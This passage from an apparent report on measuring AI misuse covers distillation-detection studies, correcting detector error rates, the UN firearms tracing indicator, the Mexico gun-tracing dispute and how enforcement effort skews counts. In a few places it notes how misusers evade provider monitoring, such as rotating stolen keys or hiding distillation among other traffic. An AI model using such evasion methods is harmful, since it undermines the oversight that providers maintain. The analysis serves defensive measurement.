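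In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to detect distillation by measuring how likely a student was to produce each candidate teacher's answers, compared with an earlier version of the same student. When they knew the teacher was among the candidates, they picked it correctly for all 19 students they had trained. Deciding whether any of the candidates was the teacher was harder. A cut-off that gave the right answer in 85.5% of controlled tests did so in only 53.6% of tests on publicly released models, where guessing would have scored 50%. Setting the cut-off using other released models with the same teacher raised this to 92.9%, but an investigator won't always have such models.

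The method also failed completely to identify DeepSeek-R1 as a teacher when the researchers used only its final answers, without its written reasoning. Users of many closed models see only a summary of the model's reasoning, so the test may be weakest for the models whose owners worry most about distillation.

*Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) traces student models to their teachers using only the grammatical patterns in the models' answers. The method identified the teacher of 18 out of 19 students trained on mathematics and 15 out of 19 trained on conversation. When the researchers removed the true teacher from the candidates, the method never named another model as the teacher. This is encouraging, but zero false attributions in 19 trials is consistent with a true rate as high as 15%. Accuracy fell sharply when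 the candidates included close relatives of the teacher, and the researchers warn that "non-detection does not establish non-use".

Even a perfect test of this kind could not settle the third finding. It could show that Claude was the teacher, but not whether the lab had used fraudulent accounts or bought saved conversations from a reseller.

### How errors distort a share

Small error rates can badly distort a share when the thing being counted is rare. A test's sensitivity is the fraction of true positives that it catches, and its specificity is the fraction of true negatives that it correctly clears. The share of cases it flags is a mixture of correct and false alarms:

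observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share).

Solving for the true share gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose a detector with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 12% of a collection of scam messages as AI-written. The corrected share is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.75, or 9.3%. In a collection of 1,000 messages, about 93 would be AI-written. The detector would flag about 75 of them, along with about 45 of the 907 human-written messages. More than a third of the 120 flagged messages would therefore be false alarms, and the correction can't identify which ones.

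If the same detector flagged 5% of the messages, the corrected share would be zero, because false alarms alone would produce that figure. With these error rates, the observed share overstates the true share when the true share is below 20% and understates it when it is above 20%. For example, a true share of 60% would appear as 50%.

The correction is only as accurate as the error rates used in it. If the specificity were 97% instead of 95%, the observed 12% would be corrected to 11.7%. If it were 90%, the result would be 2.9%. Specificity measured on student essays may easily be off by that much for scam messages. Not every published accuracy figure can be used in the formula. For example, the 90–95% that Nikolić and colleagues report is the share of flagged pairs that were truly related, which depends on how many related pairs were in their benchmark, so it can't be used as the specificity.

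Correcting for LLMmap's sensitivity of 95% and specificity of 97% only changes the observed 45.8% for the resellers to 46.6%. The small sample matters more. Even if the 24 endpoints had been selected at random, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 28% to 65%. They weren't, because the researchers chose three popular resellers.

A change of model can distort the estimate much more. Suppose AI writes half of the texts in a collection, and a detector with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity flags 50% of them. If every AI user switches to a new model for which the detector's sensitivity falls to 3.8%, as happened with Muse-Glimmer, the flagged share drops to 2.4%, though AI still writes half of the texts. Someone who knew the new sensitivity could in principle recover the true figure. But the formula would divide by 0.028, so an observed share one percentage point higher would raise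 the estimate from 50% to 86%.

### Grades of proof

Companies already state how confident they are in their findings, but these findings are often about who was responsible rather than where a model came from. Anthropic has "high confidence" in which labs ran the distillation campaigns it describes, and Google has "high confidence" that some of the COINBAIT activity overlaps with a known criminal group. The two companies may not mean the same thing by "high confidence".

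A compiler could instead grade each of the three findings separately, by the kind of evidence behind it.

| Grade | Evidence required | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Established | A direct record, such as a retained log or captured software that calls a named model | HONESTCUE's use of Gemini |
| Probable | Two independent indirect signs, or a test with known error rates on similar material | The use of AI to build COINBAIT |
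| Possible | One indirect sign, such as a detector's verdict, coding style or a seller's claim | GPT-5 at a reseller that nobody has tested |
| Undetermined | No usable evidence | The language model behind COINBAIT |

A model that a valid test has ruled out needs a separate entry, because "undetermined" would throw that information away.

The logs establish Claude's part in the chikungunya case. Based on what Anthropic has published, the competitor's part is only probable, because the evidence is the platform's design and not the competitor's records. It would become established if the competitor confirmed the traffic from its own logs. The scientists' route through the zero-retention service is also probable.

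A case has an established origin, and so counts towards the origin share, only if both the model and the point of diversion reach the top grade. HONESTCUE doesn't count, because Google hasn't published how HONESTCUE's developers got access to Gemini. A compiler who prefers a looser rule can also accept "probable", as long as they state this alongside the published figure.

### Why the untraced cases are different

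The cases that investigators fail to trace differ from the ones they trace, mainly because a model that runs on the user's own computer leaves no provider logs. One Chinese military researcher in Anthropic's report used Claude to build software for planning attacks on air defences, and connected the software to a second model on an internal network. Anthropic could see the work done with Claude, but if the researcher had used only the second model, no AI company would have had any record of the project.

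Suppose there are 200 cases, half with closed models and half with self-hosted open ones, and investigators trace 80% of the first group but 10% of the second. Of the 90 traced cases, 80 involve closed models, so closed models seem to account for 89% of misuse when the true figure is 50%. Tracing more cases at the same rates wouldn't fix this, and neither would the Rogan-Gladen correction, which adjusts for wrong test results, not missing ones.

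Whether results are missing can also depend on the provider. Of the six pairs Chen had to exclude, two involved Google's Gemini, which often omitted token counts, and one involved Claude, where limits on the number of requests interfered. Dropping the failed tests would have left fewer of those companies' models in the sample.

People compiling cases can reduce the problem by recording why each trace failed. "The provider kept no messages", "the provider did not reply" and "no provider was involved" all leave the origin undetermined, but the last suggests a self-hosted model. If most traces failed for that reason, the traced cases do not represent the untraced ones well.

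## Calculating the share of cases with established origin

Anyone calculating the share of cases with established origin must decide which untraced cases to include. The United Nations has made that decision for firearms, and its figure is the closest official model for a similar AI measure.

### The United Nations figure for firearms

One of the UN's development targets is to significantly reduce illicit arms flows by 2030. Indicator 16.4.2, meant to track progress, is the proportion of seized, found or surrendered arms whose illicit origin authorities have traced or otherwise established. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) and the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) compile it, mainly from questionnaires that governments fill in.

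To establish a weapon's origin, investigators have to find the point of diversion, where it left lawful circulation. UNODC and UNODA's *SDG indicator metadata*, the official definition, tells them to look for the weapon's last legal record, which may take several requests. Governments then sort the weapons into seven categories. The third column of the table gives the closest equivalent for AI misuse.

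| Category | Firearms | AI misuse |
|---|---|---|
| A | The weapon is in a national registry, for example as lost or stolen | The provider finds the diverted key or account in its own records |
| B | A foreign registry reveals the point of diversion | Another company's records reveal the point of diversion |
| C | An authority establishes the point of diversion in another way, such as through intelligence | Police find the answer in a reseller's files, or an informant supplies it |
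| D | Investigators tried to trace the weapon but had too little information | The service kept no records that link the request to an account |
| E | Tracing is still under way | The provider has not yet replied to a request for records |
| F | Nobody has tried to trace the weapon | Police record a scam but never ask which model wrote the messages |
| G | Nobody knows whether the weapon has a unique marking | Nobody has checked whether the case holds any traceable evidence |

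UNODC's *Firearms Trafficking*, a note that accompanies the data, gives the formula:

indicator 16.4.2 = (A + B + C) / (A + B + C + D + E + F + G).

The numerator and denominator both exclude weapons known to have no unique marking, such as homemade guns and guns with erased serial numbers. A homemade gun is excluded even if detectives have worked out where it came from. Category G stays in the denominator because some of its weapons may turn out to be traceable. The yearly values fluctuate, so the UN publishes a two-year moving average.

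UNODC and UNODA explain that the indicator measures "the efficiency with which the international community combats" illicit flows, rather than the flows themselves, which are extremely difficult to measure directly. Trafficking could double without changing the indicator, as long as the authorities traced the same proportion of what they recovered.

The share of cases with established origin is also an imperfect measure of efficiency. Some countries recover mostly marked weapons with good paperwork, and others recover mostly weapons that are hard to trace. One state may therefore trace a higher proportion than another without being any better at fighting trafficking, as *Measuring Illicit Arms and Financial Flows* (Bromley, Caparini and Malaret, 2019) notes.

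Few countries supply the necessary data. Between 2018 and 2023, 115 states answered the questionnaire at least once, but only 29 gave data the UN could use for the indicator. Coverage has since improved. Our World in Data's *Proportion of seized, found or surrendered arms* (2026), a July 2026 copy of the UN series, lists 43 countries with a value for at least one year, including Mexico but not the United States.

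Tracing data are scarcer than seizure data. Bromley and colleagues examined separate reports that 119 states sent to the UN in 2018. Forty-seven states reported how many weapons they had collected, but only 11 reported how many tracing requests they had made, and six of those had made none. Even so, Giezendanner, Costa and colleagues (2026), in *Small Arms and Light Weapons Flows and Transfer Controls*, consider the data behind the indicator among the most comprehensive on the illicit arms trade.

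An early UN analysis of 14 countries found that the authorities had established the origin of only 28% of the weapons. *Measuring the Scope and Scale of Illicit Arms Trafficking* (Vázquez del Mercado, Scaturro and Goodwin, 2025) adds that countries with high tracing success reported few seizures, while some countries with many seizures traced few of them.

Because of this pattern, the method of combining countries' shares matters. Suppose one country recovers 100 guns and traces 90, and another recovers 10,000 and traces 2,000. The average of their two shares is 55%. The UN instead adds up the numerators and denominators separately, which gives 2,090 out of 10,100, or 21%. Anyone calculating an AI figure from a small provider's well-documented cases and a national police force's scam reports would have to choose between the same two methods.

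### Where the AI version differs

The company threat reports and incident databases described earlier do not include an origin share for AI misuse. They mostly cover cases understood well enough to write about, so categories D to G are largely empty. A company could fill in these categories from its own records, without naming customers, by publishing how many investigations it opened, how many failed and how many cases it never investigated.

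Under the UN's rules, a competent authority, usually the police or another state agency, has to establish the origin. AI companies hold the relevant records, so an indicator that ignored their findings would include few cases. But a company that failed to stop thieves from taking its customers' keys may be reluctant to confirm the theft. To account for this, people compiling cases can record who established each origin and publish the share with and without the companies' findings.

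Open-weight models are a harder problem because a model that its developer gave away may have no point of diversion. Illegally manufactured guns posed a similar problem for the UN because they were never lawful, so it decided to treat their manufacture as the diversion. The equivalent for AI would be removing a model's safeguards, but that is often legal, so the indicator would count lawful acts as diversions. It would be better to count these cases separately as "no diversion" and publish the number next to the origin share.

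Leaving out untraceable cases also matters more for AI than for guns. A factory-made gun normally has a serial number unless someone removes it, but a scam message normally has no mark showing which model wrote it. Untraceable AI cases could easily outnumber traceable ones, and readers can't tell unless the compiler publishes both numbers.

Finally, the UN's rules allow separate shares for seized, found and surrendered weapons. An AI indicator should also separate cases that a provider found in its own logs from cases that began with a victim or the police. A provider that finds a case in its logs knows from the start that somebody used its model, while investigators in the other cases may have only a piece of text.

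### Choosing the denominator

Suppose a year's records contain 1,000 misuse cases, 200 of which have no traceable evidence. Investigators take up 400 of the other 800. They establish the origin of 240, fail to establish it for 120, and are still working on 40 at the end of the year. The share of cases with established origin could be any of three figures.

| Denominator | Share | Question it answers |
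|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 recorded cases | 24% | How much of the recorded misuse has an established origin? |
| The 800 traceable cases | 30% | How much of the traceable misuse has an established origin? |
| The 400 investigated cases | 60% | How often does an investigation succeed? |

All three figures are correct, but a company that wanted to look good would quote the last, which is also the easiest to improve without doing better work. If the investigators had investigated only the 200 most promising cases and solved 180 of them, their success rate would have been 90%. But they would have established 60 fewer origins, and the share of traceable cases with an established origin would have fallen to 22.5%.

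The 24% figure has the opposite weakness, because it falls whenever investigators receive cases they can't trace. If the police passed on another 1,000 scam reports with no traceable evidence, it would drop to 12%, even though the investigators had done nothing differently.

The UN's formula gives 30%, which is probably the best choice for a headline figure. But it depends on a judgement about which cases are traceable, so a compiler could raise it by classing difficult cases as untraceable. Removing 200 doubtful cases from the denominator, for example, would raise the share to 40%. The UN limits this with a rule that keeps doubtful weapons in the denominator, under category G.

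The figure for the latest year also needs revising later. If investigators solve half of the 40 open cases, the share rises to 32.5%. The UN asks countries to review the previous year's figures for this reason, though UNODC and UNODA warn that some bias may remain.

### What the unknown cases could be

Policymakers will usually want to know which channel the cases came through. If 180 of the 240 cases with an established origin came through resellers, then resellers account for 75% of the cases that investigators solved. Their share of all misuse may be different, because the origin of the other 560 traceable cases is unknown.

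If none of the 560 came through resellers, the reseller share of the 800 is 180/800, or 22.5%. If all of them did, it is 740/800, or 92.5%. The data are consistent with anything in between. In general, if *s* is the origin share and *p* is the resellers' share of the cases with established origins, then

lowest possible share = *s* × *p*

highest possible share = *s* × *p* + (1 − *s*).

The gap between the two bounds is always 1 − *s*, which here is 70 percentage points. The origin share is mainly useful for showing how far the unknown cases could move any other percentage in the same data. Collecting more cases does not by itself narrow the range. With 8,000 traceable cases and the same 30% origin share, it would still run from 22.5% to 92.5%. The range also assumes that all 240 findings are correct, and it applies only to recorded cases.

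Investigators can narrow the range without solving every case, for example by using what they learned from failed traces. If they know that 100 of the 560 cases involved a model on the user's own computer, they can rule out a reseller in those cases, and the upper limit falls to 80%.

Investigators could also draw a random sample from the 400 cases that nobody took up. Suppose they pick 100, establish the origin of 60 and find that 30 of those came through resellers. Between 30 and 70 of the sample then came through resellers, depending on the 40 they could not solve. Scaled up to all 400 cases, the range is 120 to 280. The 160 cases with failed or unfinished investigations may or may not have come through resellers, so the reseller share of all 800 cases lies between 37.5% and 77.5%, before allowing for sampling error. This calculation would not be valid if investigators picked the 100 easiest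 cases instead of a random sample.

It can also help to work out what would have to be true for a claim to hold. For resellers to account for more than half of the 800 cases, they would have to account for more than 220 of the 560 cases of unknown origin, or about 39%. Readers who know something about those cases can judge whether that is likely.

### The dispute over guns in Mexico

American politicians argued at length over this problem. In 2009, President Obama and many others claimed that more than 90% of the guns recovered in Mexico came from the United States. That June, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, made a more careful claim in *Firearms Trafficking*. It reported that about 87% of the guns that Mexican authorities had seized and American officials had traced over five years originated in the United States.

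The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) traced the guns. About 68% of the traced guns were made in the United States, and another 19% were made elsewhere and imported into the United States before reaching Mexico. ATF did not have enough information to tell whether the remaining 13% had passed through the United States.

The difficulty was the word "traced". The figures for 2008 show how many guns dropped out along the way.

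| Guns in 2008 | Number | Share of guns seized |
|---|---|---|
| Seized in Mexico | 29,824 | 100% |
| Submitted to ATF | 7,198 | 24% |
| Of US origin, according to GAO | About 6,700 | 22% |
| Of US origin, according to the Department of Homeland Security | 3,480 | 12% |

In a letter printed in the GAO report, the Department of Homeland Security called the 87% figure misleading because it ignored the guns that ATF could not trace. The department said that ATF could trace about 4,000 of about 30,000 seized guns, and that 3,480 of the traced guns came from the United States. GAO replied that it had clearly stated that the traced guns were only some of those seized, and that most traced guns had come from the United States in every year since 2004. It also recommended helping Mexico submit more guns for tracing.

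The two agencies' numbers for 2008 differ by a factor of nearly two, probably because they meant different things by "traced". GAO reports that ATF found the first shop to sell the gun for only about 52% of Mexico's requests over the five years. At that rate, ATF would have found the shop for about 3,700 guns in 2008, close to the department's 4,000. But ATF can identify the country of manufacture from the gun's description, without finding the shop. The department's 3,480 is also exactly 87% of 4,000, so its officials may have applied the five-year percentage to 2008, for which GAO's own figure was 93%.

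Two years later, *Mexico's Gun Supply and the 90 Percent Myth* (2011), from the private intelligence firm Stratfor, resumed the argument, using the department's numbers to attack the 90% claim. Stratfor pointed out that almost 90% of the guns seized in 2008 were *not* traced to the United States. This is true on those numbers, but a reader could easily take it to mean that almost 90% came from somewhere else. Foreign Policy Blogs (2011) criticised Stratfor for reading too much into guns of unknown origin.

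Both sides made assumptions about guns of unknown origin. Quoting 87% or 90% for all seized guns assumes that those not submitted for tracing resembled the traced ones, while treating 12% as the American share assumes that none of the untraced guns were American. On GAO's figures for 2008, the share of seized guns that came from the United States could have been anywhere from 22% to 100%. The fact-checking project FactCheck similarly concluded in *GAO Report* (2009) that the 90% figure might hold for all seized guns, but that no data supported it.

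GAO checked whether the traced guns were distributed across Mexico like the seized ones. It ranked the country's 31 states and its capital by guns seized and by guns traced, and found a correlation of 0.85 between the two rankings. This is some reassurance, but only about geography. The correlation could have been just as high if officials in every state had submitted mainly guns that looked American.

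The match between seizures and traces was also imperfect. Quintana Roo ranked last among states for seizures but 15th for traces, and in at least one state ATF traced more guns than the authorities had seized. This was possible because officials did not always submit a gun for tracing in the year they seized it.

The reasons guns went unsubmitted are more helpful. Officials blamed friction between the Mexican army and the attorney general's office, and a shortage of trained staff. At one point, a single person was entering all the data. These obstacles would have hindered the submission of American and other guns alike, unless the army was seizing a different mix of weapons.

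Most of the guns probably did come from the United States. For that to be true in 2008, only about 36% of the 22,626 unsubmitted guns had to be American, whereas 93% of the submitted ones were. American and Mexican officials who worked on trafficking also told GAO that most of the guns were American, and saw no reason for the cartels to look elsewhere when guns were so easy to buy in the United States. This evidence supports the claim that most of the guns were American, but not a figure as precise as 87%.

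The share was lower in later years. GAO's *U.S. Efforts to Combat Firearms Trafficking to Mexico Have Improved* (2016) reports that 73,684 of the guns seized in Mexico and traced between 2009 and 2014, about 70%, came from the United States. But the number traced to the United States rose, from about 6,700 in 2008 to an average of about 12,300 a year. Mexican authorities submitted 104,850 guns over those six years, according to the American radio station WFDD. That is about 17,500 a year, more than twice as many as in 2008. The lower share does not show that fewer American guns were reaching Mexico, because Mexico may have begun submitting a wider range of guns.

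It is easy to leave out which cases a percentage covers. Vázquez del Mercado and colleagues write that about 68% of "all recovered firearms" in Mexico between 2016 and 2021 could be traced to the United States. They then explain that ATF can analyse only the guns a country submits, so the data do not cover every gun seized in Mexico.

### What a rise in the share can mean

The origin share may rise because investigators have become better at tracing origins, because the cases were easier, or because the hardest cases dropped out of the calculation.

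To see how similar these can look, suppose the 800 traceable cases consist of 300 easy ones, where the provider has logs, and 500 hard ones, where it doesn't. Investigators establish the origin of 70% of the easy cases and 6% of the hard ones, which gives the same total of 240 as before. The table shows three changes that could happen the following year.

| What changed | Established origins | Traceable cases | Origin share | Share of all recorded cases |
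|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting year | 240 | 800 | 30% | 24% |
| Investigators solve 19% of the hard cases instead of 6% | 305 | 800 | 38% | 31% |
| A provider finds 200 more easy cases in its logs | 380 | 1,000 | 38% | 32% |
| 200 hard cases become untraceable | 228 | 600 | 38% | 23% |

The origin share rises to 38% each time, but only the first change involves better tracing. In the second, the provider might have hired more staff to search its logs, so the result partly reflects enforcement effort. The third could happen if some users switched to running models on their own computers and left no traceable evidence. The indicator would then improve even though misuse was just as common and investigators knew the origin of fewer cases.

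The gun indicator has the same weakness. If traffickers replaced hard-to-trace stolen guns with homemade guns that have no serial numbers, the denominator would shrink and the share would rise.

One remedy is to publish the share separately for easy and hard cases. In this example, only better tracing changes the success rate within either group. A compiler who wants a single figure can apply each year's success rates to the starting year's mix of 300 easy and 500 hard cases. The adjusted share rises to 38% after the first change and stays at 30% after the other two. This works only if the cases within each group are similarly difficult, because otherwise investigators could still raise the share by picking the easiest of the hard cases.

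The adjusted share would not reveal that 200 cases had become untraceable, so the compiler also needs to publish the number of excluded cases. In the last row of the table, that number doubles from 200 to 400.

The UN's two-year average would make any of these changes harder to spot. A jump from 30% to 38% would first appear as 34%, and the full increase would show only if the share stayed at 38% for another year. That delay may be reasonable for guns, which can last for decades, but AI misuse can change much faster, as the sudden jump in altered models showed. A compiler would do better to publish the raw counts every quarter, with the average alongside.

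## How enforcement effort changes the figures

A provider that hires more people to search its logs will usually record more misuse, even if its customers behave exactly as before. The formula from earlier shows why. In symbols,

*C* = *F* × *p*,

where *C* is the number of recorded cases, *F* is the true number and *p* is the detection rate. Suppose that *F* falls from 10,000 to 8,000 in a year while *p* rises from 2% to 5%. Recorded cases double from 200 to 400, although there is a fifth less misuse.

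Percentages are awkward for splitting this change into its parts. True cases fell by 20% and the detection rate rose by 150%, and those two numbers don't add up to the 100% rise in records. Logarithms do add up, because they turn multiplication into addition:

ln(*C<sub>2</sub>*/*C<sub>1</sub>*) = ln(*F<sub>2</sub>*/*F<sub>1</sub>*) + ln(*p<sub>2</sub>*/*p<sub>1</sub>*)

0.693 = −0.223 + 0.916.

Better detection added 0.916 and the fall in misuse subtracted 0.223, for a net increase of 0.693. Someone who has only the records can calculate the net increase, but needs another source for one of the two terms to work out the other.

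Even a rough estimate of how detection changed can help show how misuse changed. If detection improved by a factor of between 1.5 and 3 and records doubled, misuse could have fallen by as much as a third or risen by as much as a third. If records rose tenfold with the same improvement in detection, misuse must have more than tripled.

### Shares of channels

Shares may look safer than totals, because a general increase in effort cancels out. But effort is rarely equal across channels. Suppose two channels have 5,000 real cases each, and investigators detect 10% of the first and 1% of the second. They record 500 and 50 cases, so the channels appear to account for 91% and 9% of misuse. In general, for channels *A* and *B*,

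*C<sub>A</sub>*/*C<sub>B</sub>* = (*F<sub>A</sub>*/*F<sub>B</sub>*) × (*p<sub>A</sub>*/*p<sub>B</sub>*).

If detection in the second channel then improves from 1% to 5%, that channel's share of the records rises from 9% to 33%. A reader could easily conclude that users were switching channels, even though none had.

Failed traces make this worse, because a channel that is hard to notice is often hard to trace too. At the tracing rates from the earlier example, 80% and 10%, the first channel would account for 99% of traced cases but only half of real ones.

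### How effort and misuse affect each other

The true number, *F*, and the detection rate, *p*, seldom change independently. Greater enforcement effort may deter people, so that *F* falls as *p* rises. The records then understate the fall in misuse and may even show an increase. It is more dangerous for recorded cases to fall while misuse grows, which could happen if a company cut its investigations team.

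A major seizure may have reduced cocaine use in England while adding to the total amount seized. *High temporal resolution monitoring of illicit drug consumption across England* tested sewage from 15 treatment works throughout 2022 and found that cocaine use dropped sharply in March, at about the time of the seizure. The timing doesn't prove that the seizure caused the drop.

Enforcement can also push people into channels where they are harder to detect, so recorded cases fall and the policy looks successful. Stolen keys are attractive because, as Anthropic notes, the activity appears to come from the key's legitimate owner. The hacktivist who attacked European political organisations rotated among several stolen keys and blended in with the owners' traffic. A provider that got better at spotting fraudulent accounts might drive more attackers to use stolen keys.

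Counts of banned accounts can instead overstate diffusion. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes reseller networks that replace each banned account with a new one. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with other customers' requests to make the distillation harder to detect. Banning such a network's accounts faster would raise the number of bans even if the number of operators stayed the same.

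Investigators also tend to look where they have found something before. After banning a group of Chinese-speaking hackers, Anthropic added monitoring for related activity, which is sensible but makes similar cases more likely to turn up. Suppose two channels are the same size, and each of ten investigators finds 50 cases a year in whichever channel they work on. Six start on the first channel and four on the second, so they find 300 and 200 cases. If their manager assigns them each year in proportion to the previous year's finds, the split will stay at 60 to 40 indefinitely, and the first channel will keep looking bigger. If the manager instead moves two investigators from the second channel to the first, the finds become 400 and 100, as if the first channel had grown by a third and the second had halved.

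Publicity tends to raise the detection rate temporarily. After a well-known case, companies search for similar ones and victims recognise what happened to them, but the rate falls again as interest fades. Recorded cases therefore rise and fall even if misuse is constant.

Finally, enforcement effort can respond to misuse. If a company hires investigators because misuse is growing, its records will exaggerate the growth. If it doesn't hire any, the records may not show the growth at all, because a team that can finish only 100 investigations a year will record about 100 cases whether the true number is 1,000 or 10,000.

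### Seizures of guns and drugs

Researchers who study gun trafficking have long worried that seizure figures depend on enforcement effort. Vázquez del Mercado and colleagues conclude that the quantities in seizure records tend to reflect agencies' priorities, funding and technical ability, and they warn against treating a change in seizures as a change in trafficking. They still value the records for their information on types of weapon, their origins and where they entered the illicit market.

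Totals in customs data can depend heavily on a few countries. The World Customs Organization's *Illicit Trade Report 2023* uses a database of cases that customs agencies submit voluntarily. Members reported 3,001 weapons cases in 2022 and 2,675 in 2023, a fall of 11%, and 14 countries supplied 80% of the cases over the two years. The overall decline came from the United States, whose reported cases fell by 40%, from 2,136 to 1,282. Cases from all other countries rose by 61%, from 865 to 1,393, and the United Kingdom supplied 446 of the 2023 cases. The organisation acknowledges that such changes could come from trafficking, enforcement or reporting.

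The same report describes a fall in seizures from 6,323 to 4,852 as 13%, but those counts give a fall of 23%. Vázquez del Mercado and colleagues repeat the 13% figure. The mistake is probably in the percentage, not the counts, because the counts add up to the two-year total of 11,175 that the report gives elsewhere.

An earlier edition has a more basic problem, which is missing data. According to the World Customs Organization's *Illicit Trade Report 2021*, weapons seizures fell by 32%, from 11,337 in 2020 to 7,730 in 2021, largely because the American figures for the last three months of 2021 were missing. The United States had accounted for 92% of the 2020 total. If its missing quarter resembled the other three, reported seizures would have fallen by about 12%. Outside the United States, they barely changed, from 916 to 902.

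The ranking of countries partly reflects how much each one reports. American customs officers submit nearly all of their seizures to the database, while other countries may be more selective. Saudi Arabia appears often on the map of smuggling routes largely because it hosts the regional customs intelligence office and so reports more.

Drug researchers have an advantage because they can check seizure figures against drug residues in sewage, which reach treatment plants however much effort police put into enforcement. Goulding, Hickman and colleagues (2019), in *A comparison of trends in wastewater-based data and traditional epidemiological indicators*, found that methamphetamine in the sewage of South East Queensland, Australia, increased by about 31% a year between 2009 and 2016. The number of seizures increased by about 14% a year over a slightly shorter period. At those rates, consumption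 would almost quadruple in five years, while seizures would not quite double.

One reading of the formula is that the detection rate was falling by about 13% a year. But the drug's purity also rose from roughly 13% in 2009 to 69% in 2015, so each dose left more residue. The highest annual sewage estimate was nine times the lowest before adjusting for purity, but only 2.4 times after. Goulding and colleagues had no data on police activity, so they could not tell how much of the remaining gap was due to policing.

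Comparisons between places are less reassuring. *Comparison of pharmaceutical, illicit drug, alcohol, nicotine and caffeine levels in wastewater* (Baz-Lomba, Salvatore and colleagues, 2016) compared sewage samples from eight European cities with national seizure data. Countries with a higher number of cocaine seizures tended to have more cocaine residue per person in the sampled city, with a rank correlation of 0.89. For amphetamines and MDMA (ecstasy), the correlations were 0.49 and 0.26, and neither was statistically significant. The quantity of drugs seized was not significantly related to residue levels for any of the three. The cocaine result rests on only six countries, and the study compared sewage from 2015 with seizures from 2013.

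The British government's *Wastewater Analysis* can measure drug use by sampling sewage from the same 16 sites in England every year. AI misuse can't be measured this way, because a model running on a private computer leaves nothing for outsiders to collect.

### When a count is still informative

A count of seizures still sets a minimum for the amount smuggled. Whatever the detection rate, if customs officers seize 500 smuggled chips, smugglers moved at least 500, and the first seizure on a new route shows that the route exists.

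A trend in seizures is more believable if the agency searched the same places in the same way throughout, or if the change is too large for a change in effort to explain. It also helps if several measures agree and don't all depend on the same people. In Oslo, Goulding and colleagues found that police seizures of MDMA, drug-driving cases and the amount of MDMA in sewage all rose between 2009 and 2017. More police activity could have produced the first two increases but not the third.

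The number of seizures is usually a better guide than the quantity seized, because one large seizure can dominate a year's total. A single seizure in Mali accounted for 25,000 of the gun magazines in the 2020 customs data. Alibaba's distillation campaign would similarly dominate a count of exchanges with Claude.

Random checks are more informative still, because they don't depend on what officers already expect to find. In the 2021 customs data, 96% of the weapons-component shipments that officers found came from risk profiling, or choosing what to inspect by signs they associate with smuggling. Those shipments contained an average of 2.9 components, compared with 27.6 in the shipments found by random selection, though a few large shipments may have raised the second average. An agency that inspected only what matched its profiles would have little chance of learning what it missed.

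### Forms of effort in AI

AI companies and governments can increase their enforcement effort in several ways, which affect the records differently. A new classifier, a program that scans traffic for signs of misuse, raises the detection rate only for the kind of misuse it is designed to detect. In February 2026, Anthropic announced that it had built several classifiers to detect distillation, along with tools for spotting coordinated accounts. By then it had counted over 16 million exchanges by three Chinese labs. In September it reported over 151 million by Alibaba alone. The labs may have been distilling more, but Anthropic also had better tools for detecting it.

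Stricter identity checks may reduce the amount of misuse recorded. Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which were the most common ways to set up fraudulent accounts. A check that works stops the account from opening, so there is less misuse to record. But some of the people turned away will go to a reseller, so recorded misuse will fall by more than actual misuse.

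A provider that hires more investigators can follow up more of its alerts. Hiring more export-control officers takes longer to affect the figures, because a smuggling investigation can take years to produce an indictment. A rise in indictments this year may therefore reflect hiring from several years ago.

Providers also choose what to look for. A company that employs biologists to search for work on dangerous viruses, but nobody to search for counterfeit medicines, will find much more of the virus work, so its published cases will partly reflect its own priorities.

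All of these influences affect the number of banned accounts. Anthropic banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025). *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately* quotes Anthropic's figures for the next two six-month periods as 690,000 and 1.45 million. It is hard to believe that misuse fell by more than a third and then doubled. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans. In the first half of 2026, it received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. The ratio of overturned bans to appeals rose from about 3% to 11%, which suggests that the company had changed how it bans accounts or how it reviews appeals.

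### Child-safety reports

Child protection provides the best-documented example of detection effort raising AI figures. American companies must report child sexual abuse material they find on their services to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). These offences differ from hacking and weapons development, but the legal duty to report has produced a longer and more public series of counts than exists for either.

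OpenAI sent NCMEC 947 reports in the first half of 2024 and 75,027 in the first half of 2025, according to TechStory. The company told WIRED (*OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*) that it had invested towards the end of 2024 in its capacity to review reports. It also cited new features that let users upload images and the growing popularity of its products.

Part of this 79-fold rise comes from how OpenAI packaged its reports. The 947 reports covered 3,252 pieces of content, or more than three each, while the 75,027 covered 74,559, or about one each. The amount of content therefore rose only 23-fold. ChatGPT's weekly users had roughly quadrupled, which leaves an increase of about 5.7 times per user:

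79 ≈ 3.5 (fewer items per report) × 4 (more users) × 5.7 (everything else).

"Everything else" includes the extra review capacity, the image uploads and any change in what users were doing. The published counts can't separate these effects. They also don't measure the number of offenders, because OpenAI may file several reports about the same user or piece of content. Its total rose again in the first half of 2026, to 126,597, according to its *Trust & transparency* page.

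The rise in the national total was even more misleading. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* page gives 67,000 AI-related reports for 2024 and 1.5 million for 2025, and NCMEC attributes 1.1 million of the 2025 reports to Amazon. The Star's *Amazon found 'high volume' of child sex abuse material* (2026) reported that Amazon had been checking the data it used to train its AI models. Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* reported that Amazon had set up this reporting channel in 2024, so the surge followed the start of a new search.

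Amazon was matching files against a database of known abuse images, and said none of the material it reported was AI-generated. It had deliberately set a loose threshold for a match, which produced many false alarms. But NCMEC's form had only one box for "Generative AI", and companies ticked it for very different reasons. *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, by the Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn, describes how the New York Times treated the figures for early 2025 as evidence of a flood of AI-made images, and how a press release for a Senate bill repeated the claim. The misunderstanding lasted about six months.

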